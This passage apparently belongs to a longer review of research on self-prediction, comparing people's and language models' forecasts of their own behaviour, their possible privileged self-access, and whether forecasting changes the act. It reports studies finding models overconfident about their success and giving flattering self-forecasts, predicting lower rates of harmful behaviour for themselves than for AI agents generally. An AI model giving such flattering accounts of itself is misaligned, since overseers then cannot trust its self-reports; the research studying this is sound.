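Since 1980 psychologists have compared people's forecasts of their own acts with what they do. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions by generating more of it. The experiments bear on three separate questions. Suppose the diner says in the afternoon that she will probably order red. Is her forecast accurate? Does it rest on something only she can know, or just on her past orders, which her friend knows too? And does making the forecast change what she orders?

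### Whether the forecasts are accurate

People tend to think they are more likely than their peers to do generous things, which can't be true on average. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether people misjudge themselves or their peers. According to a review in The Psychologist, people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

Helzer, in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, reports that people's forecasts of their own behaviour correlate with what happens as well as their peers' forecasts do, but are more overoptimistic. Self-forecasts can therefore be less accurate without containing less information. For example, if three students who will score 50, 60 and 70 in an exam predict 70, 80 and 90, their forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but each is 20 points too high. Hájek holds that choosers have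 better evidence about their choices than onlookers do. If he is right and choosers made full use of that evidence, their forecasts should correlate better than onlookers' forecasts, at least for the kinds of behaviour in these studies.

Language models also overestimate how often they succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing the work, when the true rate was 22%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several leading models became less overconfident with experience, but none became fully accurate. On multi-step tasks, models that reason before answering were no better than others at predicting their success or revising their predictions.

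Training can improve a model's predictions of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a model for stating accurately, at each step of a long task, how likely it was to succeed. The model's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Only predicting the outcome of different attempts requires knowledge of the particular attempt, because an outsider who knew how hard each task was could predict which tasks the model would fail.

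In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), models predicted how much money they would send to a partner in a trust game. This addresses the question more directly than predictions of success do, because the models were predicting a choice. In most cases, their errors grew as they predicted further ahead, from one round to six.

### Whether they rest on access that others lack

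In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues designed the test that much of the later work uses. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on chosen examples) to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If both models rely only on those facts, the first should not be consistently better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour.

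Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. On kinds of task that neither had seen in training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

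In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. They did not train it on any facts about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would switch its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out what it would answer, then identifies the feature in question. This would explain the failures, because a model can't work out a whole review internally before it starts to write.

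Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out another way a model could predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Similar models predict each other well, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Hájek's twin could likewise predict Hájek's choices by asking what he, the twin, would do. To control for this, Song and colleagues compared 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They checked how well each model's answers to grammar questions matched the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to itself.

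Song and colleagues' result doesn't refute Binder's, because they didn't train their models to predict themselves, but it does show that a fair comparison needs an outsider that closely resembles the model. Some later positive results lack such an outsider. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do, but the other models came from different families. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models explain themselves better than other models can, and that how well one model explains another depends on how similar they are.

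Other studies find that models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

The broadest test is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which studied nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of tests. For example, a model had to predict, for each of many academic subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. The table gives the average correlation between various forecasts and what the models did, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

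| Forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

A model's forecasts about itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Asking about "you" mainly made the forecasts more flattering. On tests where a high rate of the behaviour was harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The three most advanced models were not detectably better than the others at predicting their own behaviour.

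The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. This may be partly because the studies tested different kinds of prediction. In Binder and colleagues' study, models predicted a feature of one short answer, which a model can compute when it reads the prompt. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models predicted how often they would do something across many situations, a rate that no single computation inside the model represents.

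Even where a model has an advantage in predicting itself, it may not be observing itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Binder's models used information an outsider lacks. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires a model to represent its own internal states, and simulating an answer doesn't require that. Jack Lindsey interprets the results similarly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

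### Whether making a forecast changes the act

Steven Sherman's 1980 experiments are the best-known evidence that predicting one's own behaviour changes it. He asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, and later made the request to them and to people who had made no prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, reanalysed his data along with later studies. The first three rows of the table come from Sherman's experiments.

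| Act | People in the study | Did it without predicting | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to write an essay against their own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Volunteer to collect for a cancer charity | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |
| Vote in the 1984 presidential election | 56 | 62% | 100% | 87% |
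| Vote in a 1986 Senate election | 1,139 | 87% | 100% | 86% |
| Resist cheating on a quiz taken home | 81 | 29% | 59% | 51% |
| Pledge money to their old university | 390 | 46% | 53% | 46% |

People who predicted that they would help the charity were too optimistic, but far more of them helped than in the group that made no prediction. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". In his other two experiments, about as many people agreed as had predicted they would, so the group's forecast was close to a fixed point.

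The effect is probably much smaller in general than these figures suggest. Wood, Conner and colleagues combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations (*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, 2015). Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues found an average of only 0.06 in 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 people (*Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, 2020). They also found signs that researchers had left some null results unpublished. In the six preregistered trials, the average was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

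Those six trials don't directly replicate Sherman's experiments. Most used health questionnaires that covered topics like attitudes, intentions or past drinking, rather than simply asking people to predict what they would do. Trials with a low risk of bias still showed an average effect of 0.07. But the registered trials are a good reason not to expect a jump from 4% to 31% elsewhere.

The comparison also shows the effect of being asked for a forecast, not the effect of the forecast itself. Spangenberg and Greenwald think that predicting makes people notice a gap between their principles and their behaviour, which they then reduce by behaving better. Velleman's theory relies on a wish to do what one expects to do, but on Spangenberg and Greenwald's account a person could change her behaviour without that wish. To isolate the effect of a self-fulfilling belief, researchers would have to change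 people's forecasts without changing their other reasons for acting.

A related experiment used predictions made by an AI system instead of by the people themselves. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what the system had predicted. The predictions followed a fixed rule and did not depend on their choices. They were right 50.7% of the time at first and 59.2% by the end, so people's choices had moved towards the predictions. People's belief in the system's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout.

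The clearest evidence from language models concerns their answers to questions rather than forecasts of their own choices. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put either "Yes" or "No" into a conversation as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this affected its answer to another question about the same topic. The first answer shifted the second in all 22 models, sometimes in the opposite direction. If forecasts work the same way, a model that has predicted its choice may choose differently from one that hasn't.

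Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is learning to predict. This happened when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the models had behaved before training. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by training the outsider, a second model that predicts the first, on how the first model behaved after its own training.

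### Forecasts made while deciding

None of these experiments tests the strong or the weak thesis, because none establishes that the forecasters were still deliberating about the choice when they predicted it. Sherman asked about a request that people hadn't yet received, and Levi accepted that agents can predict their later choices. Researchers telephoned the voters a day or two before the election, when some may already have been deciding whether to vote, but nobody checked. Binder's models answered questions about hypothetical prompts. If they did so by simulation, they worked out their answer to the prompt before describing it, so the forecast came after the choice.

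Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, come closest. They gave models 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and recorded what a model chose in ten runs with written reasoning. They then had it predict that choice without reasoning, and compared the prediction with its immediate answer to the dilemma. To measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

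KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)].

Suppose a model chooses the first action 90% of the time after reasoning. The divergence is 0.37 if its immediate answer gives that action a probability of 0.5, and 0.04 if its prediction gives 0.8. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were.

The model may have reached those predictions by analysing the dilemma more thoroughly. Naphade and colleagues found that asking another model for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, which they conjecture leads to a broader analysis. The models also made their predictions and decisions in separate runs, so none was predicting a decision it was still making.

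A better experiment could stop a model partway through its reasoning and make copies of it, which isn't possible with people. Each copy would then do one of three things:

- forecast the final choice and stop;
- finish reasoning without making a forecast;
- make a forecast and then finish reasoning.

A second, similar model would make its own forecast from the same unfinished reasoning. Suppose the first model gives option A a probability of 70% and the second gives it 50%. Of the first model's copies, 62% choose A when they make no forecast and 75% do when they forecast first. The first model's forecast is 8 points from the 62% rate and the second's is 12 points from it, so the first model is slightly more accurate about its own choice. Forecasting raises the rate by 13 points, so a model that allowed for this effect should have forecast 75% instead of 62%.

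Researchers could study people making a long decision, such as choosing between two jobs. They could ask each person at random times to predict their choice, and ask a friend with the same information to predict it too. A comparison group would rate the jobs without predicting anything, which would help separate the effect of predicting from the effect of thinking about the options. To check that people were still deliberating, the researchers could see whether new facts about a job changed their choices.

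Paying people for accurate forecasts would spoil the experiment. Under a common scoring rule, a diner who forecasts that she will order red wine with probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² if she orders it and 1 − x² if she doesn't. With a forecast of 0.7, she would get 0.91 for ordering red and 0.51 for ordering white, so the payment gives her a new reason to order red. Spohn and Levi found the same problem with bets on one's own choice. A flat fee avoids it, though people may then take less care over their answers.

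Levi could reply that someone who stops to make a forecast has stopped deliberating. But the experiment could still test his objection that such probabilities are useless, by comparing how well people and models choose with and without forecasts. If forecasts help them decide which options deserve more thought, as Rabinowicz suggests, the groups that make forecasts should choose better or faster.
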